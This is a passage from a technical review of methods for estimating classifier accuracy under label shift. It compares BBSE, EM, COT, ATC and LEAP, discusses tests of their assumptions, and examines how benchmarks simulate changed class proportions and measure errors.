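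No established accuracy estimator seems to combine COT with estimated proportions. *OT Score* (2025) comes fairly close, but it scores confidence in individual predictions and takes its proportions from predicted labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses transport to reweight labelled source data and tests the result with and without label shift, but it produces sets of labels intended to contain the true class with a chosen probability, not an estimate of accuracy. A COT estimator could take its proportions from JCPOT or nearest neighbours instead of BBSE, which would avoid the circularity in cases like target 3. It would still need outputs calibrated on the target, which class weights alone can't provide if the inputs within a class have changed.

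## What must stay the same within each class, and can that be checked?

Label shift requires the whole distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same. Most of the corrections use only the classifier's outputs, so they need only the distribution of outputs within each class to stay the same. For example, if a hospital's new scanner adds a black border to every image and the classifier ignores borders, its outputs don't change and the estimates are as good as before.

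| Method | What must stay the same from source to target |
|---|---|
| BBSE, hard matrix | The rate at which each true class receives each label |
| BBSE, soft matrix | The average output for each label within each true class |
| EM | The distribution of output vectors within each true class |
| Recall reweighting | The recall of each class |
| Average confidence | The share of correct labels at each confidence level |
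| ATC | The balance between wrong labels above the threshold and correct labels below it |
| COT | The class proportions |

The methods also have other requirements, such as an invertible matrix for BBSE and calibrated outputs for EM. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, use the name "weak prior shift" for an assumption that requires only the distribution of some score to stay the same within each class. The score can be the predicted label, a softmax output or any other function of the input.

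BBSE can be right when EM is wrong. The finer version of the example's classifier splits the cases it labels A into two groups, with confidence 0.92 and 0.52. Suppose the target is half A and half B, and all the B cases labeled A move into the 0.92 group. Every case keeps its label, so BBSE with a hard matrix still correctly estimates B's share at 50%. EM estimates it at 42%, because those B cases now look more like typical A cases.

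### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can't replace these assumptions. Even if the user knows the source distribution p(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs q(x) exactly, more may be needed to find the target accuracy. For an arbitrary classifier, this knowledge determines the target accuracy if and only if it also determines q(y|x), the target probability of each class given the input.

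The "if" part is simple, since anyone who knows q(x) and q(y|x) can calculate a classifier's accuracy. For the "only if" part, suppose that two versions of the target, q and q′, fit everything the user knows but give different label probabilities for some inputs. Take a classifier that labels an input A wherever q gives B a higher probability than q′ does, and labels it B wherever q gives B a lower probability. It makes more errors on those inputs under q than under q′. Its labels on all other inputs don't affect the comparison, because q and q′ agree there. The classifier therefore has two possible accuracies, and more unlabelled data would not show which is correct.

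A method that estimates accuracy from p(x, y) and q(x) gives the same number for q and q′, but the classifier's accuracy differs between them, so no such method can be right for both. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, but a particular classifier's accuracy can be easier to estimate. For example, under label shift, a classifier that labels 90% of each class correctly is 90% accurate, even if we can't determine the new proportions.

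Target 1 shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. The same outputs have different implications under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Implied share of B | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with each confidence still correct | 0.635 | 0.859 |
| Label shift | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Unchanged class proportions | 0.500 | Between 0.07 and 0.93 |

The range in the last row comes from the label counts alone. COT uses the softmax outputs to choose a value within it, 0.798.

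In Garg and colleagues' example with two bell curves, covariate shift and label shift imply the same error if the classes are equally common in the source and the classifier divides the inputs at the midpoint between the curves. A wrong sign in their derivation led them to state that the errors differ for every classifier. Their general result still holds, since it needs only one classifier whose error differs between the two assumptions.

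### What BBSE does on target 3

On target 3, where the recall of B has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50, BBSE estimates B's share at 0.346 instead of 0.50. With the source recalls, the accuracy estimate is then

0.654 × 0.95 + 0.346 × 0.70 = 0.863.

The true accuracy is 0.725, down from 0.825 on the source data, but the estimate is higher than 0.825. About 10 points of the estimate's error come from using the old recall of B. The other 4 come from BBSE overestimating the share of A cases, which the classifier usually labels correctly.

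In general, if the recall of B falls by δ, the accuracy estimate is too high by

q_B δ × (2r_A − 1) / (r_A + r_B − 1),

where q_B is the true share of B and r_A and r_B are the source recalls. In the example this is 1.38 q_B δ. If the recall of A falls by δ instead, the estimate is too high by only 0.62 q_A δ. The classifier then assigns extra B labels, BBSE concludes that B has become more common, and B's lower recall brings the estimate down. For instance, if the classes stay even and A's recall falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the true accuracy is again 0.725, but BBSE's estimate is 0.787.

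BBSE can still be worth using when recall has changed, if the class proportions have also changed a lot. When B makes up 80% of cases, BBSE's estimate is closer to the true accuracy than average confidence is until B's recall has fallen by about 24 points, from 0.70 to 0.46. When the classes are even, as in the source data, average confidence is closer after any fall in B's recall.

### How the distribution within a class changes

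A class often contains subtypes that nobody has labelled. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of ecologists who count plankton in photographs and group the species into broader classes. When one of these classes becomes more common, it is often because a single species has multiplied, which also changes the mix of images within the class.

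Target 3 could arise if B has two subtypes and only the harder one occurs on the target. If the subtypes are equally common in the source, and the classifier labels 90% of one and 50% of the other correctly, B's recall falls from 0.70 to 0.50. González and colleagues point out that this would be ordinary label shift if the subtypes were classes of their own. A developer could label the subtypes separately in the source data, but two predicted labels wouldn't provide enough equations to estimate the three resulting proportions.

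Instruments can change too. A camera may be damaged or used under different lighting, which alters the images of every class while the class proportions stay the same. The cases themselves can also change, as when a virus mutates and causes different symptoms.

BBSE can overestimate accuracy when the target includes a class that is absent from the source. Suppose that A and B each make up 45% of a target, and the other 10% belong to a new class that the classifier always labels A. BBSE estimates proportions only for A and B, so it divides the whole target between them and estimates an accuracy of 0.839. The true accuracy is 0.743, because every case of the new class counts as an error.

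Label shift is also the wrong assumption when the input determines the label, as when a dermatologist labels a photograph. The rule for assigning labels can also change. If a company starts counting three-star reviews as negative, the same set of reviews is divided differently between the two classes.

### Estimated proportions under several kinds of shift

González and colleagues tested how well methods estimate class proportions under different kinds of shift. They trained logistic regression models on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points for models trained on data in which half the reviews were positive.

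| Test samples | Counting labels | Averaging outputs | BBSE, hard | BBSE, soft | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product mix, 50% positive | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Same product mix, 75% positive | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Share of books 50 points higher, 75% positive | 9.3 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Only books after training on electronics, 50% positive | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
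| Only books after training on electronics, 75% positive | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 19.0 | 23.6 |

When the product mix stayed the same, the corrections greatly reduced the error on samples with more positive reviews. They still helped when the share of books rose by 50 points. But when the models were trained only on electronics and the samples contained only books, the corrections could increase the error. With class proportions unchanged, EM was off by 20 points, while averaging the outputs was off by 6.5. When the models were trained on books and applied to electronics, EM was off by 11.5 points.

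These results suggest that a moderate violation does not necessarily ruin a correction, especially if the proportions have changed. But they concern proportions, and estimating accuracy also requires the new recalls, which even a perfect estimate of the proportions would not provide.

González and colleagues also simulated hidden subtypes by changing only the number of positive book reviews. The corrections became less accurate than under pure label shift, while the uncorrected methods became more accurate, but only by coincidence. The training data had twice as many positive reviews of books as of electronics, so the classifier recognised positive book reviews more easily. When positive reviews became rare, most of those left were about electronics. The classifier missed more of these, which partly offset its usual tendency to overcount a class that has become rare. González and colleagues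 also changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive, and every method became less accurate as the training and test definitions diverged.

### The single-cell study

A change of instrument seems to have caused larger failures in the cell-labelling study that Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues published in October 2026. The labelled source data came from a method that separates cells before reading their genetic activity, while the target data came from one that reads it with the cells still in the tissue.

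On the cell data, using class proportions estimated by BBSE, RLLS and EM gave only 4.7% to 17.8% of the gain in correct labels that the true proportions gave. On the images of household objects, where each class's appearance also changes, the estimates gave 29% to 43% of that gain.

Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues blame the label-shift assumption, citing the three estimators' similar performance on three datasets. This is weaker evidence than it looks because BBSE and RLLS are hardly separate tests. They gave identical results on the main cell dataset, as they would if RLLS's penalty were too small to matter. Poor calibration may also have hurt EM's performance.

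Still, the assumption is the most likely cause. Even rough estimates could have helped, because moving the proportions only 30% of the way from the source mix to the true one gave half of the gain. EM also seems to have overestimated the share of the classes that were scarcest in the source relative to the target, since their recall was 0.672 with EM's proportions and 0.546 with the true ones. The study measured copied labels, not accuracy estimates, so it shows only that the proportions can be badly wrong when the instrument changes.

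### Testing whether label shift fits

A user can test label shift only if the classifier's outputs let them sort the target cases into more groups than there are classes. With k classes and b groups, b − 1 of the groups' shares can vary freely, because the shares add up to one. Fitting the k − 1 free class proportions to these shares leaves b − k independent checks.

With predicted labels alone, b equals k, so nothing is left to check. This is why BBSE fits target 3 perfectly even though its estimated proportions are wrong.

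A check is possible with finer outputs. The next table uses the three-output version of the example's classifier. As before, B cases labelled A on target 3 fall into the two confidence groups in the same ratio as on the source. The last column shows the mix of the source's A and B columns that best fits target 3 by maximum likelihood, which is 39% B.

| Output | Source, class A | Source, class B | Target 3 | Best fit |
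|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A, confidence 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.395 | 0.443 |
| Labelled A, confidence 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.330 | 0.252 |
| Labelled B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.275 | 0.304 |

No mix of the source classes can put 33% of cases in the middle row, because A puts 26% there and B puts 24%. The usual goodness-of-fit statistic is

n × Σ (observed share − fitted share)² / fitted share,

where n is the number of target cases. For 1,000 cases it is about 32, and chance alone would give a value above 6.6 only 1% of the time. This calculation treats the source rates as exact. If the developer measured them on 500 cases of each class, the statistic falls to about 16 after allowing for the extra error, which is still clear evidence against label shift.

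Smaller changes are harder to detect. With the same samples, the test at the 1% level has about an even chance of detecting a 13-point fall in B's recall. A fall of that size already makes BBSE's accuracy estimate 9 points too high. Collecting more target cases would help only a little, because the error in the source rates would remain.

Vaz and colleagues propose a test that works with a continuous score and needs no groups. For two classes, it proceeds as follows:

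1. Find the mix of the two source score distributions that comes closest to the target's scores, and record the remaining distance. One option is the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative curves.
2. Estimate the share of each class on the target, and draw a smooth curve through the source scores of each class.
3. Generate artificial source and target samples from these curves, with the same sizes as the real ones. Label shift holds in these samples by construction.
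4. Measure the distance in step 1 for many such samples. The p-value is the share of them with a distance at least as large as the real one.

(The printed algorithm counts the artificial distances that are no larger than the real one, which looks like a mistake.) Step 3 also generates new source samples, so the test accounts for error in the source data. The likelihood test of Saerens and colleagues instead assumes label shift and checks whether the proportions have changed. In simulations where one class grew from 20% to 60% of cases and label shift held, the test by Vaz and colleagues wrongly rejected it about 5% of the time, as intended. The test usually detected changes in the scores within a class.

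### What no test on unlabelled data can find

Vaz and colleagues also describe a case that their test misses. If one class takes on the score distribution of the other, the target scores still match a mix of the source classes. In one of their simulations, the scores average 0 in one class and 2 in the other. If the lower average rises to 2, the test can't detect the change.

The same problem occurs whenever some cases of one class start to look like typical cases of another. Suppose 31% of the B cases on target 3 now look exactly like A cases, while the rest look as they did before. B's recall is again 0.50, but the three shares become 0.472, 0.253 and 0.275. Label shift would produce the same shares in a target with 34.6% B, so the fit is perfect. EM would also return 34.6%, and the accuracy estimate would again be 0.863, although the true accuracy is 0.725.

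The test could miss a change within a class when a screening programme starts to find a disease so early that the images still look healthy. It is better at detecting the change caused by a new scanner, which makes images look unlike either class. A poor fit is therefore a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a good fit is only weak reassurance.

COT's assumption that class proportions stay the same also can't be verified without labels. Target 1's outputs fit label shift perfectly, with 80% of cases in class B. But the same outputs could come from a target with even classes if 60% of the A cases had come to look exactly like B cases. That would be a strange coincidence in most applications, so if label shift fits well with proportions very different from the source's, that is evidence against COT's assumption, though not proof.

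### What a small labelled sample adds

Vaz and colleagues show how to combine a few target labels with an estimate based on label shift. Let L be the share of B among the labelled target cases, and let R be the estimate from BBSE or a similar method. Their combined estimate is

wR + (1 − w)L, with w = MSE(L) / (MSE(L) + MSE(R)),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The more precise estimate gets more weight. They tried this with 10 to 50 target labels on five datasets. When the two estimates were about equally precise, combining them reduced the typical error by about 30%. When one was much better, the combined estimate was about as good as that one.

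The formula is risky if label shift may not hold, because it accounts for R's sampling error but not its bias. On target 3, with the same sample sizes as before, the standard error is 0.026 for BBSE's estimate and 0.071 for an estimate from 50 target labels. The formula therefore gives BBSE 88% of the weight, and the combined estimate is about 36.5%, although the true share is 50%.

It would be better to use the 50 labels to check the accuracy estimate first. On target 3, BBSE predicts that the classifier will get about 43 of the 50 labelled cases right, but on average it gets only 36 right. The difference is significant at the 5% level in roughly three out of four samples. The check also works when B cases have come to look like A cases, because it compares the classifier's labels with the true ones. If the label-shift estimate fails the check, the user can discard it and label more cases.

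### Weaker assumptions and their costs

Generalised label shift, which Garg and colleagues take from earlier work by Tachet des Combes and others, replaces the input x with a summary h(x) that contains all the information in x about the class. It requires only that

q(h(x)|y) = p(h(x)|y).

For skin lesions, h(x) might record the shape and colour of the lesion but not the lighting or the camera. Garg and colleagues write that replacing x with h(x) in the label-shift formulas gives correct error estimates. For a fixed classifier, this also requires that its predicted labels depend only on h(x). If the classifier has learned to respond to a ruler that one hospital places beside suspicious lesions, its recall can change when the rulers disappear, even if the distribution of h(x) stays the same.

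The developer also has to find the summary h. A network can learn an h that makes the source and target look compatible, but without target labels the developer can't check whether h has the same distribution within each class in both. The impossibility result applies here too, so learning h replaces one untestable assumption with another.

Sometimes the inputs only need to stay the same within subgroups that nobody has identified. Garg and colleagues prove this for ATC in a simple model with two features. One always separates the two classes, and the other is a misleading clue that usually agrees with the class, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows. The classifier uses both, so all its mistakes are on cases where the clue disagrees with the class. The cases below ATC's threshold also come from that group, and on the source there are as many of them as there are mistakes.

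If the group becomes larger on the target, the mistakes and the cases below the threshold increase in the same proportion, so ATC remains correct, although BBSE's source recalls would be out of date. But ATC depends on the distribution within each group. When Garg and colleagues narrowed the range of the reliable feature, so that more cases lay near the class boundary, ATC overestimated accuracy.

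Sparse joint shift is a compromise between fixing everything within a class and fixing nothing. Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed it in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022). It lets the class proportions and a few features change together. Write s for the features that change and r for the rest. The assumption is that

q(r|s, y) = p(r|s, y),

so the remaining features have the same distribution as before among cases with the same class and the same values of s.

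For example, suppose that the classifier labels 90% of adult B cases correctly but only 50% of B cases in children, and 95% of A cases in both. Half of the source cases in each class are children. If a new clinic treats only children, with even classes, its outputs match target 3. BBSE with the pooled source rates gives the wrong answer of 0.863. With the rates for children it gives

q_B = (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.50,

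and the accuracy estimate is 0.725, which is correct.

Dividing the data by age makes the accuracy estimate less precise. Of the 500 labelled source cases in each class, only 250 are children, and the classifier separates the classes less well among them, so the estimate's standard error rises from about 0.012 to 0.035. Each additional feature divides the labelled data further, and some combinations of feature and class may have almost no source cases.

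The calculation is also easy here only because the user knows that age is the feature that matters and has recorded it. A user who doesn't know which feature matters must search through the possible ones, and two features may explain the same unlabelled data but imply different accuracies. If the feature is missing from the data, such as a hidden subtype of a disease, sparse joint shift doesn't help.

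## How is a shift in class proportions simulated for benchmarks?

To test an accuracy estimator, researchers need target datasets on which they know the classifier's true accuracy, preferably with shifts of many sizes. Real deployments rarely provide these, so most researchers make their own from a labelled test set. They choose new class proportions and pick cases from each class until the sample matches them. They give the estimator the inputs without the labels, then use the labels to compute the true accuracy.

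### Drawing the sample

Take a test set with 1,000 images in each of ten classes, and suppose the target should be 40% cats, with the other nine classes equally common. Sampling without replacement uses each image at most once. The cats run out first, so the target can have at most 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 images. In general, the limit is the smallest value of

(available cases of class y) / q(y)

over all classes. Larger shifts usually mean smaller targets, and an estimator may then do worse on them partly because it has less data. Using the same sample size for every shift avoids this problem, but the most extreme shift then limits the size of all the others.

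Sampling with replacement allows a target of any size, but it repeats images. A target of 10,000 would contain 4,000 cats drawn from 1,000 photographs, so each photograph would appear about four times. If the classifier's recall on cats is 0.70, an estimate from 4,000 different photographs would have a standard error of 0.007, compared with 0.016 for 4,000 draws from 1,000 photographs.

Lipton and colleagues split the data into training, validation and test sets, then sampled with replacement within each split. If they had resampled before splitting, copies of the same image could have ended up in both the data used to compute the confusion matrix and the target set, and the estimates would have looked more accurate than they were.

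A hundred targets drawn from one test set are not a hundred independent tests. If the 1,000 cats happen to be unusually hard to recognise, every target will contain unusually hard cats. Repeating the whole experiment with different splits shows how much this affects the results.

### Changing the source or the target

Researchers can create the same distance between source and target class proportions by resampling either dataset, but the two designs test different things. Changing the target takes less computation because one trained classifier can be used for every shift. Changing the source requires training a new classifier each time, and that classifier usually recognises the scarce classes less well. Resampling the source also leaves fewer labelled examples of those classes for measuring recall. A recall of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.014 when measured on 1,000 validation images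 of a class, and 0.046 when measured on 100.

*RLSbench* changes class proportions only in the target data, on the grounds that developers can often choose the proportions in their training data but have little control over the data that arrives later. This is reasonable for a balanced training set, but less so for a rare disease, where developers may struggle to find enough cases. LaSCal's tests with imbalanced source data and balanced targets are closer to that situation.

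### Ways to choose the proportions

The table applies three common schemes to ten equally common classes. The last column is the total variation distance from equal proportions.

| Scheme | Resulting proportions | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one class to 50% | One class at 50%, nine at 5.6% | 0.40 |
| Remove 80% of one class | One class at 2.2%, nine at 10.9% | 0.08 |
| Shrink four classes to 1% each | Four classes at 1%, six at 16% | 0.36 |

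Lipton and colleagues call the first scheme tweak-one shift. On CIFAR-10, they set one class's share to each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results over all ten choices of that class. The distance is the gap between the chosen share and 0.1, so their tests ranged from no shift to a target with only one class. Alexandari and colleagues similarly raised the share of healthy eyes in the retinal photographs.

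The second scheme, knock-out shift, removes part of one class from the training and validation sets. Lipton and colleagues used it on MNIST to see whether a statistical test on the classifier's outputs could detect a shift. Before the removal, their training, validation and test sets had 20,000 images each. Removing a whole digit class lowers its proportion by only 0.1, so the scheme suits the study of small shifts. It can still be difficult for BBSE, because after an 80% removal the class weight is 0.1 / 0.022, or about 4.6, and BBSE has to estimate it from a fifth of the usual examples.

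The third scheme, minority-class shift, makes several classes scarce at once, as in a collection of species photographs where a few common animals account for most of the pictures. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues included it in their tests of RLLS. Li and colleagues' imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 applies the same idea more gradually.

The three schemes above produce very regular proportions. Dirichlet shift draws them at random, so several classes can grow and shrink by different amounts. The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions, with one positive parameter per class. The relative sizes of the parameters set the average proportions. Their sum, called the concentration, sets how closely the draws cluster around that average, so a large concentration gives small shifts.

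Lipton and colleagues kept the source classes equal and drew the target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, with α = 0.1, 1 and 10 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000 for α, with 20 draws for each value. Alexandari and colleagues also used Dirichlet draws. *RLSbench* uses α = 0.5, 1, 3 and 10, with two draws for each value, and also keeps a version with the original proportions.

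### The same α can mean very different shifts

These settings are easy to misread because α has two meanings. In one convention, each class's parameter is α, so with ten classes the concentration is 10α. This is the usual reading when a paper gives a single number, as Lipton and colleagues do. In the other, each class's parameter is α times its original proportion, so the concentration is α. *RLSbench* prints this formula.

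For k equally common classes and concentration s, write a = s/k and b = s − a. The expected total variation distance from equal proportions is

k × a^a × b^b / (B(a, b) × s^(s+1)),

where B is the beta function. For ten classes, the formula gives these distances:

| α | α is the parameter of every class | α is multiplied by each class's proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
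| 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The largest possible distance is 0.90, when only one class remains. With the formula printed in *RLSbench*, α = 10 gives an expected distance of 0.35, which is larger than the shift in target 1. But the paper groups α = 10 with no shift and describes the change as absent or very small, which fits 0.12 better. The experiments may have used the first convention, or the description may understate the change. The paper doesn't make clear which.

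The difference matters even more in Lu and colleagues' test of COT under what they call mild label shift. They report parameters equal to 50 times each class's proportion and cite *RLSbench* for the procedure, but 50 is not one of the settings in *RLSbench*. The next table gives the expected distance when classes are equally common.

| Number of classes | Parameters as printed | Parameter of 50 for every class |
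|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The printed setting produces a moderate shift with ten classes and a very large one with 1,000. The parameters sum to 50 regardless of the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes each parameter is only 0.05, and a few classes take most of the probability mass in every draw. If every class had a parameter of 50 instead, the shift would be mild for any number of classes.

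COT's results suggest that the real shifts were small, because its average estimation error on corrupted CIFAR-100 was slightly lower under mild shift than with unchanged proportions. If the distance had been 0.48, COT should have badly overestimated the classifier's error on lightly corrupted images, much as it does for a perfect classifier, because a network still gets most of those images right. This evidence is indirect, and we can't tell from this test how well COT handles large shifts until someone establishes how large these shifts were.

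When the original classes are unequal, multiplying α by their proportions can also make rare classes nearly disappear from many draws. With α = 10, a class that starts at 1% gets a parameter of 0.1. In about half of the draws, its share falls below one in 10,000, so a sample of ordinary size probably contains no cases of it. Its average share is still 1% because occasional draws give it a much larger share.

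The distance also varies between draws with the same α. With ten classes and every parameter equal to 1, its standard deviation is about 0.08, so two draws could easily have distances of 0.27 and 0.43. Papers should therefore report the distance for each sample drawn, not only α. The smallest and largest class weights would be useful too, because a distance of 0.1 could come from one class disappearing or from ten classes changing slightly.

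### Protocols from quantification

The standard procedure in quantification research is the artificial-prevalence protocol. With two classes, researchers vary class B's share over a grid, typically 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and draw the same number of samples at each value. The grid covers shifts of every size in both directions, which a handful of Dirichlet draws may not.

A grid becomes impractical with many classes. Ten classes in steps of 5% allow about 10 million different mixes. Researchers instead draw the proportions uniformly from the simplex, the set of all proportions that add up to one. For k classes, they can do this as follows:

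1. Draw k − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Sort them, and add 0 at the start and 1 at the end.
3. Use the k gaps between neighbouring numbers as the class proportions.

With three classes, draws of 0.62 and 0.15 split the interval from 0 to 1 into proportions of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.38. This is equivalent to sampling from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. Drawing k random numbers and dividing each by their total instead favours balanced mixes. With ten classes, it gives an expected distance from equal proportions of about 0.25, compared with 0.35 for the first method.

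Uniform sampling makes every mix of classes equally likely, but some sizes of shift are still much more likely than others. With ten classes, only about 2% of draws give any class a majority. With 100 classes, about 95% of draws have a distance from equal proportions between 0.32 and 0.41, so the benchmark tests essentially one size of shift. The shift in a screening programme where nearly everyone is healthy is far outside that range.

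The two-class grid gives extreme mixes as much weight as plausible ones, though a pneumonia detector, for example, will hardly ever be used in a clinic where 95% of patients have pneumonia. The natural-prevalence protocol instead draws random samples from the test set, so class proportions shift only by chance. This is more realistic if the test set resembles the target data, but the shifts are small. If a class makes up 20% of the test set, its share in samples of 500 has a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points.

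### What resampling guarantees

Researchers choose cases at random within each class, so resampling leaves the distribution of inputs within a class unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Label shift therefore holds by construction. This makes resampling a good way to test whether BBSE, EM and LEAP work when their assumption is true, and how much data they need, but it can't test whether the assumption is true in a hospital.

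The benchmark's design also determines which estimators have an advantage. Resampling meets the assumptions of label-shift methods but violates COT's assumption that the class proportions stay the same. Corrupting images while keeping the proportions fixed does the reverse. How estimators rank on one kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how they rank on the other.

The guarantee depends on choosing examples at random from the whole class. González and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by changing only the number of positive book reviews.

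Pure label shift is probably uncommon outside benchmarks. *RLSbench* gives the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases rose and fell while treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself also changed.

### Changing the inputs as well

A more demanding design resamples the classes of a target dataset whose inputs already differ from the source. *RLSbench* calls this combination relaxed label shift. It builds 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The target may contain corrupted images, drawings instead of photographs, tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images from other regions and years, or income records from other US states. Resampling the target classes expands the 56 pairs to 560.

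The benchmark compares 13 adaptation methods, many of which did worse than the unadapted classifier when class proportions changed severely. It reports the accuracy of the adapted classifiers, not estimates of a fixed classifier's accuracy, but researchers could use the same targets to test estimators.

Combined designs are useful because the two kinds of change can interact. In the two-class example, suppose the recall of B falls to 0.50, as in target 3, and B also rises to 80% of cases, as in target 1. The true accuracy is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.590. The table gives the error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points, with a plus sign if the estimate is too high.

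| | Average confidence | BBSE with recall reweighting | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, no change | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.5 |
| Target 1, new proportions only | +10.9 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Target 3, lower recall only | +8.3 | +13.8 | −3.4 |
| Both changes | +24.1 | +22.2 | +19.4 |

COT's estimate is within five points of the true accuracy on targets 1 and 3 but almost 20 points too high when both changes occur. Testing each change separately would have missed this. The fall in recall lowers accuracy more when B is common, and COT misses many of the new mistakes because it assumes the wrong class proportions.

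Researchers should therefore test all four combinations in the table. If they report only the last row, readers can't tell which change caused the error. They should also vary the severity of each change, because a method may work with slight blur and a large change in proportions but fail with heavy blur and a small change in proportions.

### Data whose proportions really changed

Some datasets contain natural changes in class proportions. Lu and colleagues write that the datasets they took from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, include label shift. *RLSbench* also takes datasets from WILDS but describes the changes in its original data as minor or absent, so it resamples them. Medical data can show larger changes, as in the appendicitis study and the skin-lesion collections.

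Natural shifts are the most realistic test, but each pair of sites gives only one size of shift, and the inputs within each class have usually changed too. Researchers can partly separate the two effects by resampling the target data to match the source's class proportions. In the appendicitis study, for example, they could resample the Düsseldorf children until appendicitis was as common among them as in Regensburg. Any remaining change in a model's accuracy, beyond sampling noise, would come from changes within the classes.

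### Measuring the errors

Common measures of error in estimated class proportions use the absolute error for each class. *RLSbench* reports the sum of these errors, the ℓ1 error, which is twice the total variation distance. Other papers report the average over classes. With two classes, if B's true share is 80% and the estimate is 76%, the ℓ1 error is 0.08 and the average is 0.04. Averages are hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of classes, since an ℓ1 error of 0.20 gives an average of 0.02 with ten classes and 0.002 with 100.

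Relative error divides the error for each class by that class's true share. Estimating 3% for a disease that affects 1% of patients is an absolute error of two percentage points but a relative error of 200%. This measure suits work on rare classes, but it is undefined when a class is absent, so researchers usually add a small constant to the proportions.

Lipton and colleagues and several later papers instead report squared error in the class weights. Errors on classes that are rare in the source count for more under this measure. An error of one percentage point in a class's target share changes its weight by 0.02 if the class makes up half of the source, but by 1 if it makes up 1%. Squaring makes the second error 2,500 times as large as the first. The second error may still have little effect on the accuracy estimate, which depends on the class's target share and recall.

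The usual measure for accuracy estimates, and the one Lu and colleagues use, is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy over all targets. The average signed error is also worth reporting because it shows whether a method tends to overestimate accuracy, but it is misleading on its own. For example, the errors of average confidence on targets 1 and 2 are equal and opposite, so they average to zero.

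Even the mean absolute error can hide failures at large shifts. Suppose a benchmark has ten targets based on the two-class example. B's share differs from the source's 50% by 5 points in eight of them and by 45 points in the other two. Average confidence is off by 1.8 points on each of the eight and by 16.3 on each of the two, for a mean error of 4.7 points. A method that was off by 5 points on every target would rank lower, although it would be much more accurate on the two large shifts. The median, which Alexandari and colleagues report for errors in the weights, can hide such failures completely. In this example, the median error of average confidence is 1.8 points.

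The mix of shift sizes in a benchmark therefore affects the ranking as much as the methods do. Plotting each method's error against the realised distance avoids this problem, because readers can look at the shift sizes they expect. If space allows only a table, researchers can group the targets by distance and report the mean and worst error in each group.

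## Which estimators have done best in published comparisons?

When researchers have simulated label shift on tabular data, LEAP and difference of confidences (DoC) have usually given the most accurate estimates. Most of this evidence comes from the Italian group that developed LEAP. Researchers have done much less testing on deep networks under large changes in class proportions.

### LEAP on tabular data

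Volpi and colleagues tested LEAP on 29 two-class datasets and 24 datasets with 3 to 26 classes. They trained five kinds of classifier on each dataset: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. They then drew 1,000 target samples of 100 cases, with every mix of classes equally likely, and measured the average absolute error of the accuracy estimates.

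Some of that error is unavoidable. If a classifier is 80% accurate in the population, its accuracy on 100 cases will differ from 80% by about three points on average, so even an estimate of exactly 80% would be off by that much.

The comparison included ATC, DoC, the nuclear norm and the plain source accuracy, along with three other estimators:

- The dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the space of input features. A regression turns this into an accuracy.
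- L-CBPE is corrected confidence, with LaSCal doing the correcting.
- Q-COT is COT with estimated class proportions in place of the source proportions. No established estimator worked this way, so Volpi and colleagues built one for the comparison, taking the proportions from KDEy.

O-LEAP, the version that uses all the equations, had the lowest average error, both with two classes and with more. It was also the method most often best, or statistically tied for best, on individual datasets. DoC was the strongest alternative, especially with many classes.

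On two-class data, ATC, the nuclear norm, the dispersion score and L-CBPE became less accurate as the shift in class proportions grew, while DoC, Q-COT and most versions of LEAP stayed fairly stable. L-CBPE's decline is unsurprising because LaSCal has only one temperature. When the proportions had barely changed, the source accuracy often beat every other method, because corrections add sampling noise and there was almost nothing to correct.

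With more than two classes, every method got worse as the shift grew. Q-COT did best at the two largest shifts, but few datasets allow shifts that large, so this is weak evidence in its favour. On average, Q-COT was one of the weaker methods, possibly because COT can be wrong even when it is given the exact proportions, as in the two-class example, where it is off by 12 points on target 2.

Volpi and colleagues also varied the method that supplies LEAP's class proportions. On selected datasets, O-LEAP did much worse with raw counts of predicted labels than with KDEy's estimates. It did only slightly better with the true proportions than with KDEy's, so a better method than KDEy would have helped little there. Most of the remaining error came from sampling, and it was largest on a dataset with only 150 cases. The choice of method mattered more with many classes, where LEAP did badly with BBSE's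 proportions.

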